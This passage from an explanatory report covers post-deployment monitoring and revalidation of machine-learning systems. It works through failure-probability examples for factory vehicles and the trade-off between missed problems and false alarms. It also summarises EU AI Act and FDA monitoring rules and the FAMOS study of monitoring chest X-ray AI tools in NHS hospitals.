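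Bensalem and colleagues doubt that machine learning models can reach ultra-high reliability, since the models lack complete specifications and their failures are easy to find. A safety case can rely less on the model if the system has other protection, such as a laser scanner that stops the vehicle independently of the camera. The model can then be allowed a higher failure probability, provided that the model and the scanner do not tend to fail together.

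### How to respond to an alarm

The right response depends on what has changed. The table applies once someone has ruled out a simple fault, such as a dirty camera.

| Finding | Response | What the factory needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tested conditions have changed in frequency | Recompute the failure probability | New frequencies and the old failure rate in each condition |
| Conditions are new | Restrict use and test | Labelled tests in the new conditions |
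| Concept shift is suspected | Collect labels | A random sample of recent demands |

Suppose the vehicles fail on 0.0001 of demands by day and 0.001 at night, and the factory claims an overall failure probability below 0.0003. When 90% of demands occur by day, it is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019

If the factory adds night shifts and the mix becomes 60/40, it is

0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046

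The claim no longer holds, although the vehicles' failure rates by day and by night have not changed. Solving the same equation for the limit of 0.0003 shows that the claim holds only if at most 22% of demands occur at night. The factory can therefore limit night work, make the vehicles safer in the dark or revise the claim. This recalculation needs no new labels, but it assumes that both rates have stayed the same. Supporting each rate with 95% confidence requires about 30,000 failure-free demands by day and 3,000 at night.

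A new condition has no measured failure rate to put into the formula. Suppose a new machine sometimes fills part of the hall with steam. Until the factory has tested the vehicles in steam, the cautious assumption is that they always fail there. At the original mix, the claim allows another 0.00011 failures per demand, so no more than about 1 demand in 9,000 may occur in steam. In practice, the factory would have to keep the vehicles out of that part of the hall.

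The number of tests needed in steam depends on how common steam is. About 300 failure-free tests in steam would support a failure probability below 1% there. If steam affected 1% of demands, it would contribute at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the total would be 0.00029, just within the limit. If steam affected 10% of demands, it could contribute up to 0.001 even after the same tests, more than three times the limit for the whole system.

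Revalidating the claim after concept shift requires labels because the old failure rates may no longer apply. Suppose workers start wearing dark uniforms that the camera often fails to distinguish from the floor, and the monitor's input features do not include clothing. The factory could review 3,000 recent daytime demands and reject the claimed rate if it found at least two failures. If the rate were still 1 in 10,000, the factory would wrongly reject it 3.7% of the time. If the rate had risen to 1 in 1,000, the factory would correctly reject the claim 80% of the time. Detecting a tenfold rise this way takes about a tenth as many labels as supporting the original claim.

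Besides triggers that come from the data, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists retrained models, replaced sensors, changes to tools or workspaces, new users and newly discovered hazards as reasons to revalidate. It recommends analysing the impact of each safety-relevant change. A minor change may need only targeted tests, while a change to the system's core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

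### Silence and false alarms

A monitor may raise no alarm because there is no problem, because it cannot detect the problem that exists, or because it has stopped working. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* mentions stale data, wrong thresholds and interrupted services among the ways a monitor can fail. An operator can rule out some of these failures by regularly feeding the monitor data with a known change and checking that it raises an alarm.

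The absence of accidents is weak evidence for similar reasons. According to the same survey, it may reflect little use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. When failures are rare, chance alone can explain why none have occurred. If the factory's vehicles fail on 1 demand in 10,000, they have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 demands without a failure. If they fail ten times as often, the chance is still 37%. Near misses, unexpected stops and human corrections are more frequent than accidents, so recording them can reveal a problem sooner.

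Adding monitors reduces the number of missed problems but can make each alarm less informative. The monitor described earlier detects 80% of harmful shifts and raises a false alarm in 5% of other months. If one month in ten has a harmful shift, about 64% of its alarms are right. Suppose the hospital adds 19 independent monitors with the same false alarm rate, none of which can detect this kind of shift. At least one monitor will raise an alarm in most months, and only 14% of the months with an alarm will contain a harmful shift.

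Staff who have investigated six false alarms for every real one may start ignoring alarms. If they investigate only a quarter of the months with alarms, they will miss most harmful shifts, however sensitive the monitors are. The hospital can avoid this by setting a false alarm rate for the whole collection of monitors and keeping the first response quick. A data engineer might spend ten minutes looking for a changed laboratory code before anyone orders a label audit. Suspending the classifier should require stronger evidence, unless waiting could cause serious harm.

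### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act places the main duty to monitor on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers of high-risk systems must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The data must let them evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. They also need a written monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

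The article doesn't specify a statistical test, false alarm rate or sample size. Since it calls for performance data, testing only for changed inputs would probably not be enough.

Deployers, such as hospitals and banks, also have duties. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in the wording from before the 2026 amendments, requires them to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A drift alarm does not automatically give them such a reason, so deployers would do well to decide in advance which alarms do.

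Revalidation can become a legal requirement when the provider changes the system. The European Commission's *Article 43*, as worded before the amendments, requires a substantially modified system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

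Most of this has no practical effect yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Article 113*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and their requirements, but not the chapter on monitoring. The duty to monitor has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, although providers have little to measure compliance against until the other sections take effect.

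In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets a medical device manufacturer make modifications that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised with the original application, without submitting a new one (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The plan should describe the modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

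Such a plan could let the maker of a sepsis classifier recalibrate it for an older population after a predefined validation test, but it would not by itself tell the maker when recalibration was necessary. The FDA addressed that question in separate draft guidance in January 2025. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports that, under the draft, manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after a device goes on sale. The agency was still planning a final version in spring 2026, according to MedTech Dive. Device industry groups argue that existing quality rules provide sufficient controls, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

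Automotive standards come closer to specifying how monitoring should support a safety case. UL 4600 covers defining indicators, collecting violations and making the improvements that should follow, and it requires engineers to consider updating the indicators whenever they update the software. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, recognises arguments based on a component's record in use, but Herd and colleagues point out that it does not prescribe how to make such an argument for machine learning, where performance depends on conditions and can change over time. According to Cheng and colleagues, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault, treats the safety engineering of machine learning as a continuous process.

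### Monitoring in hospitals

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Hospitals may monitor some of the others themselves, but the paper describes current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. According to the paper, patients may already have been harmed by the time doctors notice a decline in a tool's performance.

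The Mayo Clinic monitors AI usage, failures, data drift and user feedback, with automatic alerts and dashboards, and Stanford has made monitoring part of its formal governance. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) report both examples in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, where they also tested a label-free monitoring platform at two National Health Service trusts in the UK. The platform processed 898 chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other with two commercial AI tools, and sent only summary results to a central dashboard. The study simulated deployment on old X-rays, so its alarms could not affect patients' care.

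The first of the three things FAMOS monitored was the images. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust as unusual, and about 90% of these had quality issues, most often poor positioning of the patient. Flagging them could help a radiology department find images to retake. However, the number flagged is not evidence of drift, because the researchers based the threshold on the 90th percentile of scores from the same X-rays, so close to a tenth would have exceeded it with or without drift.

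The platform also used CUSUM charts to track how often each tool reported each finding, adjusted for age and sex. Most rates were stable, but the charts signalled a change in three findings for one tool and one finding for the other. Each chart had a false alarm rate of about 5%, and Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts, so some of these signals may be due to chance. Without labels, the charts also could not distinguish a change in the patients from a change in the tool's accuracy.

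Finally, FAMOS measured how often four readers at each trust accepted the AI's results over ten sessions. Agreement showed no trend at the first trust, but at the second the fitted rate rose from about 70% to 83%. This could mean that the readers were starting to rely on the AI too much, or that they had learned when it was right. The study couldn't determine which, because it had no correct answers to check against. No individual reader crossed the control limits.

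The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers lost the second trust's results on images and AI outputs because they extracted the data too late. They recommend longer retention and automatic archiving. A hospital trying to reconstruct the cause of an alarm two months later would have lacked the same data.

Several members of the research team work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform. The study is good evidence that a hospital can run such monitoring on tools from different suppliers and see results on the dashboard about 20 seconds after an image arrives. It did not test any corrective action. Researchers would need a trial in live use, with labels to check what the monitor missed, to find out whether alarms lead to earlier revalidation and fewer missed diagnoses.
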